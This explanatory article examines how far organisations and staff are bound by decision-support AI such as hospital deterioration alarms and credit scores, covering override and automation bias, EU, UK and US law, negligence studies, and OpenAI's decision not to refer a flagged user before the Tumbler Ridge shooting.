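# Must an organisation act on the advice of its own decision-support AI, and what happens when staff refuse to use it?

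## What does it mean to be bound by a decision-support tool?

A decision-support tool is software that gives a score, ranking, warning or recommendation to whoever makes the decision. Hospitals use such tools to spot patients who are getting worse, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and child protection agencies to sort incoming reports. Insurers and retailers use them too. Some are machine-learning models, and others are little more than a points table. Because the software does not make the decision, the organisation has to settle how far its output binds the people who receive it. They may be free to ignore it, required to explain themselves if they do, or required to follow it.

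### From data to decision

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto built CHARTwatch, a model that estimates which patients on its general medicine ward are likely to die or need intensive care. The ward has 78 beds and takes about 4,000 admissions a year. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system works. Once an hour, a script pulls each patient's age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs from the hospital's databases. The model turns them into a risk score for each six-hour window, and a second calculation accounts for changes in the score over time. Thresholds then divide the scores into low, medium and high risk. When a patient enters the high band, the system pages the doctors and the charge nurse, who runs the shift. The hospital recommends that staff respond by following a "clinical pathway", which includes checking vital signs every four hours.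 A doctor still has to order the checks and decide how to act on the results.

A rule that staff must obey the tool also binds them to its alert threshold, which people choose before any particular patient arrives. A lower threshold catches more patients in trouble but raises more false alarms. The Toronto clinicians wanted few false alarms and suggested two for every true one. The team therefore picked a cut-off at which, on past data, about 40% of flagged admissions went on to a bad outcome (death, or a move to intensive care, the step-up unit or palliative care). In live use the figure was 27%, or roughly 2.7 false alarms for each true one. Some of those false alarms may have been successes, because an alert counts as false if staff respond and the patient recovers on the ward.

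### Law, rule and reason

Suppose a decision-support tool pages a doctor about a patient she thinks is fine. The law might still require her to act, through a statute, a regulator's order or a court's view of reasonable care.

Her employer might also have adopted a rule. NSW Health's *Recognition and management of patients who are deteriorating* (2025) is an example, although it covers colour-coded charts of vital signs, not AI. Staff must respond when a reading crosses a line on the chart. The directive is mandatory for public hospitals in New South Wales and a condition of their subsidy, so a hospital manager cannot waive it, but the health department that issued it can withdraw it at any time.

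Finally, the advice might be good enough that ignoring it needs a justification, whatever the law and the rulebook require. This is being bound by reason, and it is hard to establish. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* reports that physicians at the Toronto hospital network were right less than a third of the time when they predicted death or the need for intensive care, and that this finding led to CHARTwatch. In live use, only 26% of the admissions that CHARTwatch flagged ended in death or intensive care. The two figures probably do not measure the same thing, so they cannot show whether the model predicts better than physicians or whether physicians should defer to it.

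A fair comparison needs the tool's and the decision-makers' judgements on the same patients. An organisation can collect both through shadow running, in which it records the tool's outputs without showing them to the decision-makers. St. Michael's began running CHARTwatch silently in November 2019 and started its pilot in August 2020, using much of the time between to find faults in the data. The laboratory had changed its test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, and unreliable database connections led the team to drop medication records and nurses' notes from the model.

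An obligation on the hospital is not automatically an obligation on each employee. The hospital may owe its patients a working response to alarms without every nurse owing obedience to every alarm. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, separate responsibility, the obligation to perform a task, from accountability, the liability for ensuring that someone performs it. Managers can delegate the task; in most circumstances they stay liable for it. The employees who work with a tool usually had no say in whether the organisation adopted it, and so the three draw a limit: "Responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making." A nurse who can neither question a score nor set it aside cannot answer for what follows from it. (She still answers for what she sees at the bedside, and for telling someone.)

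Who made the tool also matters. St. Michael's could alter CHARTwatch itself, and when feedback showed that a few patients were triggering a great many alerts, its team silenced each patient's alerts after the fifth. Stanford Hospital uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a product of the records company Epic. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stanford checked the index on 6,232 of its own patients and chose its own alert threshold and response, but the algorithm remained Epic's. A buyer can answer for how it checked and uses a score, but may be unable to explain why a patient's score is 66.

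With so many people involved, there may be nobody who clearly answers for a given case, which Adensamer and colleagues call a "responsibility vacuum". In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze traces the difficulty to the usual conditions for blame, which require that a person controlled the action and was in a position to know what they were doing. With an automated system, it can turn out that nobody meets either condition. Goetze argues that builders and users should take responsibility anyway, by explaining the system's decisions, apologising for its errors, and replacing it if they cannot explain it. This tells people how to behave after a failure, but not who had the authority beforehand, which an organisation's rule must settle.

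### Five rules for the same alarm

A hospital could attach any of these rules to an identical high-risk alert.

| Rule | What follows the alert | Who decides | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | The score appears on the ward list and nobody has to respond | The treating doctor | The doctor, for the care; the hospital, for the accuracy of what it displays |
| Advice | Staff should consider a suggested response | The treating doctor | The doctor, who may have to explain the choice; the hospital, for the quality of the advice |
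| Presumptive rule | The recommendation stands unless someone with authority records a reason to depart from it | Whoever holds that authority | That person, for departing or declining to; the hospital, for the default |
| Trigger rule | A given output sets off a given action, fixed in advance | Whoever fixed the threshold and the action | The hospital, for the rule; staff, for carrying out the action and for what they do next |
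| Mandatory compliance | Staff carry out the recommendation and may not depart from it | Whoever adopted the rule | The hospital, for the result; staff, for competent execution |

The last column applies the limit that Adensamer and colleagues propose. Organisations do not always keep to that limit or to a single row. At Stanford, a score of 65 out of 100 alerts the nurse and the doctor and instructs them to meet briefly and go through a checklist, but no particular treatment has to follow. The meeting falls under something like a trigger rule, while the treatment falls under advice.

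NSW Health deliberately combines different kinds of rule on one chart. A reading in the blue zone calls for more frequent observation. In the yellow zone, the nurse consults the nurse in charge, they decide together whether to call for a clinical review, and they record the decision either way. In the red zone, staff must call a rapid response. A training slide from South Eastern Sydney Local Health District labels the yellow zone "Discretionary Activation" and the red zone "Mandatory Activation". Even in the red zone, only the call is mandatory, and the team that arrives assesses the patient and chooses the treatment. A senior doctor can authorise different limits, with a written rationale, for a patient whose normal readings fall outside the standard ones. Short-term changes lapse after 12 hours at most. This works like a presumptive rule, except that the doctor departs from the standard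 before the alarm rather than after it.

A trigger rule is more dangerous when its fixed action is to treat the patient than when it is to summon staff. Calling a team needlessly wastes some staff time, but giving fluids needlessly can harm the patient. Scientific American reported in February 2026 on Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, whose hospital's system flagged an elderly woman for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Protocol called for intravenous fluids, but Hart found that she was a dialysis patient, for whom a large dose is risky. According to *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, a March 2025 Associated Press story in the Manila Bulletin, Hart's supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway, and the patient got a slow infusion instead only after a nearby physician stepped in.

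The same rule can also bind people of different rank differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes a nurse at UC Davis who was sure that a sepsis flag on a leukaemia patient was wrong. She needed a physician's approval to override it and said she could face discipline if she was mistaken, so she drew the blood. The test came back negative. UC Davis described its algorithms as a starting point for clinical assessment. That may well be accurate for a physician, who could approve an override, but for the nurse compliance was close to mandatory, because she took a personal risk if she departed from the rule and nobody took one by following it.

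Staff sometimes bargain over whether a tool's output binds them. National Nurses United, a union, recounts how nurses at one hospital prepared to picket until management stated in a memo that only a registered nurse could make the final decision about the hours of care a patient needs. One of the nurses added that it was now up to them to enforce it. Enforcement matters because a tool can determine decisions even when it is officially only advisory. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* questions whether medical AI can accurately be described as merely advising clinicians, given how readily people under time pressure accept a computer's output.

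### Adherence and influence

One way to assess what a tool does in practice is to measure adherence, the share of cases in which the decision matches the tool's recommendation, whether or not the tool caused the match. Pou-Prom and colleagues report a version of this, the share of alerts after which staff took vital signs as often as the pathway specifies. It averaged 65% in the first months and 74% in the winter of 2021–22. Nurses often check sick-looking patients anyway, so the percentage doesn't show how many of the checks the alert prompted.

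Let R be the tool's recommendation, D₁ the decision a person makes after seeing it, and D₀ the decision the same person would have made without it.

- Adherence = the share of cases in which D₁ = R
- Influence = the share of cases in which D₁ ≠ D₀

Suppose a tool flags 10 of 100 patients. If the doctors would have stepped up care for exactly those 10 anyway, adherence is 100% but the tool's influence is zero. Now suppose the doctors would have stepped up care for nobody, but act on 4 of the 10 because of the alerts. Adherence falls to 94% (the 4 flagged patients plus the 90 whom everyone left alone), or to 40% if the hospital counts only flagged patients. Yet the tool has now changed four decisions, and those four may be the reason to have it.

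Nobody can observe D₀ once a doctor has seen the alert, so measuring influence requires a comparison group. Gallo and colleagues compared patients whose scores peaked just below the threshold of 65 with similar patients whose scores peaked just above it and triggered the alert. Among about 950 patients within seven points of the threshold, the alert cut the rate of escalations (emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests) by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). Where the hospital had calculated scores silently, they found no significant jump at 65. So a tool whose advice nobody had to take seems to have changed what happened to patients. However, the interval is wide, and it includes zero when the comparison extends to patients more than nine points from the threshold. Deaths did not measurably change. The estimate also covers the score,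 alert and meeting together, so it doesn't show how much the score contributed.

In Toronto, the evidence of influence comes from a before-and-after comparison. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports 26% fewer unexpected deaths once the tool was in use, in a study that also followed specialty units without it. The pandemic had reorganised the ward shortly before the launch, so the finding depends heavily on how comparable those units were. *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis* notes that early warning tools have often failed to improve outcomes, and cites a successful one that came with dedicated surveillance teams and structured follow-up.

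### Ways of departing from the tool, and of following it too far

An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, as when a doctor reads a high-risk alert, examines the patient, and leaves the plan unchanged. Non-use means not opening the tool, entering data into it or consulting it. The Toronto charge nurses, for example, get an email twice a day that lists every patient's risk group, to help them match experienced nurses to the sickest patients. A charge nurse who never opens the email is not using the tool. Adensamer and colleagues cite research in criminal justice and web journalism where managers praised new tools and employees avoided them as far as they could. Both overrides and non-use can appear in a log as an alert with no response, but someone who overrides has looked at the recommendation and can say why it was wrong.

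Automation bias is following a tool's advice despite good evidence that it is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The product was fictitious and its suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, so these are not rates to expect in clinical practice.

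People can also rely too much on a tool when it gives no warning. In the experiment *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to warn them than when they had no software. Staff using CHARTwatch have many opportunities to make the same mistake, since about 44% of the bad outcomes in live use occurred in patients who had never reached the high-risk band.

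Algorithm aversion is rejecting a tool's advice even though the tool is more accurate than one's own judgement. A doctor who meets two false alarms on Monday and ignores every page until Friday would be an example, provided that the records show the model doing better than she does. That proviso is easy to forget. Hart objected to a sepsis protocol because he had found a dialysis catheter, and nobody should call that aversion. Neither label fits on behaviour alone; both need evidence about who was likely to be right. (Selective adherence, which means following advice when it matches one's prior view and setting it aside when it does not, can look like healthy independence from the outside.)

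### Two kinds of refusal

When staff "refuse to use the AI", they may mean that they reject its advice. They think the scores are wrong or that the judgement is theirs to make, so they will not enter data into the tool, open it or act on it. The nurses who demanded the memo on care hours were defending their authority in this way.

Staff may also object because their leaders ignore the tool's output. Suppose the charge nurse in Toronto reads the email, asks for another nurse because three patients are at high risk, and is refused every time. After a month she stops reading it. She doesn't dispute the scores, but she sees no point in reading them when the people who control staffing treat them as optional. From the unopened emails alone, her hospital couldn't distinguish her from a colleague who distrusts the model. If it responded by making the tool easier to ignore, it would worsen the problem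 she objects to.

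## Does the law oblige an organisation to follow its own tool?

Data protection law, the EU's AI Act, public law and the law of negligence impose no general duty to follow a decision-support tool's recommendations, and some of their rules limit how far an organisation may tie its decisions to a score. Of the five rules a hospital could attach to the same alert, mandatory compliance is therefore the most likely to cause legal trouble.

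There are two large qualifications. A public authority that publishes a policy on how it will use a tool generally has to follow the policy. And a professional who departs from a tool without a good reason may pay for it later, if somebody comes to harm and the records show that the software was right. (A particular statute can also attach a duty to a particular output, and a warning may create duties towards people outside the organisation.)

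### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A clear example is a website rejecting a loan application without anyone looking at it. It is less clear whether the article applies when a bank employee signs the refusal after reading a score that another company calculated.

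That was roughly the position of a German woman whom the court papers call OQ. A lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse declined to intervene, OQ appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the EU's highest court whether calculating the score was already an automated decision.

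In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union answered yes in these circumstances.

1. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.
2. The regulation doesn't define "decision". The court read the word broadly enough to cover the result of calculating how likely someone is to repay.
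3. SCHUFA's software produced that result automatically. If the score is itself the decision, it no longer matters for this condition that a bank employee acts on it afterwards.
4. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly.
5. So calculating the score is an automated decision in its own right when a lender draws strongly on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

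The court was worried that applicants could be left without an explanation of their score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, because it had decided nothing. The bank would have to explain it but couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

Where Article 22 applies, it works as a prohibition, even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, people must be able to get a human to intervene, give their views and contest the result.

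Suppose a bank binds itself to a credit score by adopting a rule that nobody who scores below 600 gets a loan. The rule gives the score a determining role, which is what brought SCHUFA's scoring under Article 22. A bank is much safer if its staff read the score alongside other evidence and often lend to people with poor scores. A clause in the manual allowing staff to depart from the score would probably not be enough by itself, since SCHUFA's customers were formally free to lend to whomever they liked.

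The scope of the judgment is less certain. The case involved one company that calculates and another that decides, and the court relied on that separation. If a single organisation did both, a court would be more likely to look directly at what its staff contributed. There is also no percentage threshold for "draws strongly". High adherence wouldn't prove it, because the bank might have refused most of the same applicants anyway. Many outputs also affect people too little for Article 22 to apply. It probably doesn't cover an alert that calls a doctor to a bedside, but it might well cover a score that determines who gets a scarce treatment.

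The European Commission has proposed to loosen Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the proposal as a move away from the general ban. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed a draft compromise among the member states' governments that appeared to drop the change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). Until legislators adopt an amendment, the court's reading of Article 22 still applies.

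### The British version

The United Kingdom inherited the same article but has replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. A decision now rests solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Approving 300 scores an hour without opening a file would probably not count as meaningful involvement. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

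The larger change is that the Act replaces a general prohibition, which had narrow exceptions, with a more permissive scheme that relies on safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and doesn't apply to earlier decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance at the end of March.

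A British lender can therefore let a score make the initial decision on a loan application, provided that it tells applicants about the decision, lets them make representations and contest the outcome, and gives them access to a human who can intervene and undo the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use health data or other sensitive data.

### The AI Act and the power to override

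The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, explicitly covers both overriding a high-risk system and choosing not to use it. Its rule on human oversight, which appears with the July 2026 amendments in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able "to decide, in any particular situation, not to use" the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stop it, and remain aware of what the Act calls automation bias.

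Article 14 regulates how providers build and supply a system, and the abilities it lists apply "as appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't give individual nurses a right to ignore an alarm. Employment law governs whether an employer may discipline a nurse for doing so.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The authority requirement is awkward for many workplaces. The nurse at UC Davis who needed a physician's approval to override a sepsis flag did not have that authority. A European hospital could perhaps copy that arrangement by naming the physician as the overseer,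 but the physician would then have to be reachable when the alarm goes off.

The duty to follow the provider's instructions is the closest the Act comes to making an organisation respond to its tool. If the instructions for a deterioration alarm specify that a clinician should examine the patient after each alert, the hospital has to organise its use of the alarm accordingly, but it doesn't have to accept that the patient is deteriorating. However, the Act expressly requires a deployer to tell the provider and the authorities, and suspend use, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

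For some biometric systems, the Act goes further and forbids acting on the output alone. If a system identifies people remotely, for instance from a face in a crowd, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have each confirmed it, with exceptions in policing, migration and border control. Police who run facial recognition on recorded footage may not rely solely on its output to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

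None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products already covered by EU safety law. Credit scoring falls under the earlier date and medical devices under the later one. A European hospital therefore has almost two years before the Act requires it to give anyone the authority to override an alarm, though it can do so now.

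### Public authorities and their own policies

Public bodies face further limits because they usually exercise powers that a statute has given only to them. English courts have developed these limits over decades in cases unrelated to software, but the principles apply fairly well to decision-support tools.

An authority with a discretion may adopt a policy for using it, but must not apply the policy so rigidly that it stops considering individual cases. Lawyers call this fettering the discretion. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a ministry had a policy of refusing investment grants for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because an authority may have such a rule if it is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A child protection agency could likewise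 adopt a policy of visiting every family above a certain score, but it would risk fettering its discretion if its staff refused to hear why a particular score was wrong.

*Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government*, from the same year, is closer to the problem of tools. The housing minister had refused permission to dig gravel on good farmland, under a policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let his colleague make the decision. An official who turns down every application that a program flags is open to the same criticism, and more so because a program holds no public office.

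These cases protect an authority's freedom to depart from a tool's advice, but ignoring the tool can still be unlawful. An authority must consider whatever its governing statute expressly or impliedly requires. It need not consider other material, unless that material is so obviously important that no reasonable authority would leave it out. The authority decides how much weight to give each relevant matter, within the bounds of reason. If a statute makes a risk score relevant, as Kentucky's does for bail, a decision-maker who never looks at the score makes a legal error, but looking at it and disagreeing is not in itself an error.

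An authority can also create obligations for itself by publishing a policy. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court considered the detention of foreign prisoners awaiting deportation. The Home Office's published policy set a presumption in favour of releasing them, but its officials followed an unpublished policy of detaining nearly all of them. The court held the detentions unlawful, and Lord Dyson explained that a decision-maker must follow its published policy unless there are good reasons not to. The claimants received only nominal damages, because the Home Office could and would have detained them under the published policy too.

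In *Mandalia* (2015), a student applying to extend his stay sent bank statements that covered too few days. The immigration authority's instructions told caseworkers to ask applicants for such missing evidence, but his caseworker refused the application without asking. The Supreme Court held that the refusal was unlawful. The student did not have to show that he had relied on the instructions, because he was entitled to have his application decided in accordance with them.

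Suppose a child protection agency publishes a policy that whenever a report scores 15 or more, a supervisor will review it the same day and either send a social worker or record a reason for not doing so. Three things might happen to a report that scores 17.

- A supervisor reads it, finds that the score rests on records about a different family with the same surname, writes that down and sends nobody. The agency has departed from its tool and kept to its policy.
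- Nobody reads it for a week. The agency has broken its policy, and needs a good reason for that, even if it turns out that the family never needed a visit.
- The supervisor sees the mix-up over the surname but sends a social worker anyway, because her manager has told her that no exceptions are possible. Here the agency has followed its tool, but it has departed from its policy and probably fettered its discretion too.

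In this way a policy about a tool can bind an authority although the tool's output cannot. English public law sits comfortably with a presumptive rule, but badly with a published one that managers quietly replace with something stricter or looser, since that is close to what the Home Office did in *Lumba*. (Private insurers and retailers are mostly outside these rules, although a contract or a regulator may hold them to their own published promises.)

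### A score at sentencing

In the United States, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin faced a similar question about criminal sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The case concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him as high risk, and the trial judge mentioned the rating when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Like OQ in Germany, Loomis objected that he couldn't test a score whose workings the vendor kept secret. He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence.

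He lost, but the court limited how judges may use the tool. They may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The report containing the score must carry written warnings, including that the tool's method is secret and that studies have questioned whether it rates minority offenders' risk too high.

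Wisconsin reverses the usual demand for reasons. A judge there has to explain the sentence as if there were no score, whereas a presumptive rule requires the decision-maker to explain a departure from the score. It is hard to tell whether Wisconsin's requirement restrains anyone, because nobody can observe the decision the judge would have made without the score (D₀ in the notation used earlier). A judge can nearly always cite the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's record, and those reasons will read the same whether or not the score added two years.

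### Negligence when the tool was right, and when it was wrong

Medical negligence requires a duty of care, a breach, and harm that the breach caused. When a clinician disagrees with a tool, the argument is usually about breach, which depends on what a competent clinician would have done with the information available at the time. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support the doctor and whether that opinion withstands logical scrutiny. American juries traditionally compared the doctor's conduct with customary practice, but in many states they now consider more broadly what a reasonable physician would have done.

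None of these tests makes the tool's advice the standard of care. A doctor who rejects the advice is not negligent merely because it turns out to be correct. She might have examined the patient and found a good explanation for the worrying readings. But the alert is evidence that the tool flagged a possible problem in time, and she will have to explain what she did about it. She will have little defence if she never looked at the alert.

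A clinician who follows wrong advice isn't automatically safe from liability either. If Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada, had followed the sepsis protocol and harmed his dialysis patient, the protocol would have been a weak defence, because he knew about the kidney trouble that made the usual treatment dangerous. If the patient had shown no sign of kidney trouble, the protocol would have been a much stronger defence.

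Few malpractice cases about AI have reached a verdict, so much of the evidence on how these arguments fare comes from mock jurors. Legal scholars had predicted that doctors would be penalised for taking unorthodox advice from an AI, because the law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this prediction in March 2020 (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). A sample chosen to represent US adults read about a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a very unusual one (4,500 mg). The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and in every version the patient was harmed. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. The team analysed 1,356 responses after excluding some participants, including those who failed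 comprehension checks.

The lowest rating, 3.87, went to the doctor who rejected a recommendation of standard care. He both defied the AI and gave an unorthodox dose, so his rating doesn't isolate the effect of rejecting its advice. The table therefore compares doctors who gave the same dose after different AI recommendations. It also includes the American results of a 2023 replication by Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), reported in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

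| Study | Dose the doctor gave | Rating if the AI had recommended it | Rating if the AI had recommended the other dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobia and colleagues | Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| Tobia and colleagues | Unusual | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| Tacconelli and colleagues, US sample | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
| Tacconelli and colleagues, US sample | Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |

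In both experiments, agreeing with the AI helped the doctor by the same amount whichever dose he gave. Giving the standard dose also helped, but by less (0.68 points in 2020 and 0.29 in 2023). So a doctor who rejects unorthodox advice and gives the standard dose does not gain the protection that the legal scholars expected. In 2020 participants rated him slightly lower than a doctor who followed the advice, and in 2023 there was no clear difference. Participants were more forgiving of doctors who followed bad advice than of doctors who rejected good advice.

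The benefit of agreeing was about a third as large in the replication. The researchers recruited through a different survey company and excluded almost half of the participants, so the smaller benefit is weak evidence that Americans had become less impressed by AI. The direction of the effect was the same, which is probably as much as these numbers can support.

Tacconelli and colleagues also put the case to 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians were more lenient overall. They too rated a doctor who rejected standard advice (5.31) below one who accepted it (6.03), but they rated accepting the unusual dose about as highly as accepting the standard one. This suggests that having experts judge the case doesn't remove the pressure to agree with a tool. However, both experiments used the same invented cancer case, with no lawyers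 or rival experts, and assumed that the patient was harmed.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied a more common situation, in which an AI flags something on a scan and the radiologist misses it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how they gave more than 1,300 members of the public two hypothetical lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied whether an AI was involved, whether it had found the problem, and whether participants learned its error rate. In the brain bleed case, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had caught it.

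Support for the patient fell from half to a third in the case where the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, once participants learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. Bernstein says that learning the error rates also made people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict the AI. A hospital that measures its tool's performance may therefore be collecting evidence that could help defend its staff. At St. Michael's, a doctor who had examined a flagged patient and left their care unchanged could point out that most flagged patients there did not have a bad outcome.

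The order of work also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later experiment with the same brain bleed case, in which 282 mock jurors read that the AI had flagged the scan and the radiologist had found nothing. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care when she had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, against 53% when she had read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. As AJMC (2026) notes, nobody knows whether a second reading would also help when the AI misses the abnormality, and a mock verdict may not predict a real one.

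A radiologist who overrides a correct flag risks a lawsuit with her disagreement on record, but she risks very little by ordering an unnecessary scan. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, points out that patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of the extra tests, and everyone shares the expense. Clinicians are legally free to disagree with the software, but the risk of being sued gives them a reason to agree with it more often than its accuracy justifies.

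The law also tends to focus on the person nearest the patient. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, ran simulated consultations with NHS clinicians and actors playing patients, and both groups assumed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians may become "liability sinks", who absorb blame for choices that others made earlier about the system. An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence, so the hospital may well pay the damages, but the clinician is still named in the claim and her licence may be at risk. In the brain bleed experiment, changing the number of readings changed the result by more than 20 percentage points, yet in most hospitals the radiologist does not choose the workflow alone.

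## What does a company owe when its own system raises a warning?

When CHARTwatch pages a doctor, the hospital already owes the patient care, and the alert only affects what that care should be. A company's duty is less clear when its software detects that a customer may be planning to hurt strangers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faced this question in June 2025, when its software flagged a user. Its staff read the conversations, and the company banned the account without telling the police. About eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

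### From the flag to the apology

In June, OpenAI's abuse detection identified Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press in *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*. OpenAI considered referring her to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), decided that the account didn't meet its threshold for referral, and banned it for breaking the usage policy. The company has confirmed this outline.

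Much less is certain about the discussion inside the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Van Rootselaar had, over several days, described scenarios of gun violence. According to that report, about a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some saw a risk of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police, but the managers decided against it.

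People who have since sued OpenAI make stronger claims. According to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, they allege that the company's investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. The plaintiffs make this last claim "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but don't claim to know it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, and said that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon disputes who decided and why, but doesn't address whether investigators recommended a referral.

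Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack. On 10 February 2026, according to the police, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the RCMP once it learned of the shooting.

Later that month, OpenAI told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a letter that it would refer the June 2025 account to the police "if it were discovered today". Global News reports that Ann O'Leary, who wrote the letter, said the company had loosened its criteria "several months ago". The change therefore probably came before the attack, and apparently nobody had applied the new criteria to the banned account. Solomon asked OpenAI to recheck the messages it had flagged over the past year, and The Logic's *Ottawa demands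 OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* adds that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told him this was under way. Any organisation that decides its threshold was too high faces the same problem with the cases it has already closed.

In April, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*.

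OpenAI also restated its policy that month. An earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, said that reviewers who found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others "may refer it to law enforcement". *Our commitment to community safety* says of an imminent and credible risk that "we notify law enforcement". Read literally, the new wording makes notification automatic once a human, rather than the software, finds such a risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and the criteria now account for users who never state the target, means and timing of an attack.

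### The high bar and the case against it

In June 2025, OpenAI's threshold for calling the police about a user was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The Standard reports that the company set the threshold high out of concern that broader alerts could cause unintended harm. OpenAI has cited privacy as its reason for not referring people who talk about harming themselves.

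These are serious reasons. A novelist, a frightened teenager and a person with intrusive thoughts may all describe violence to a chatbot. A police visit could terrify any of them, and if such visits became common, people who need to talk about violent thoughts might stop.

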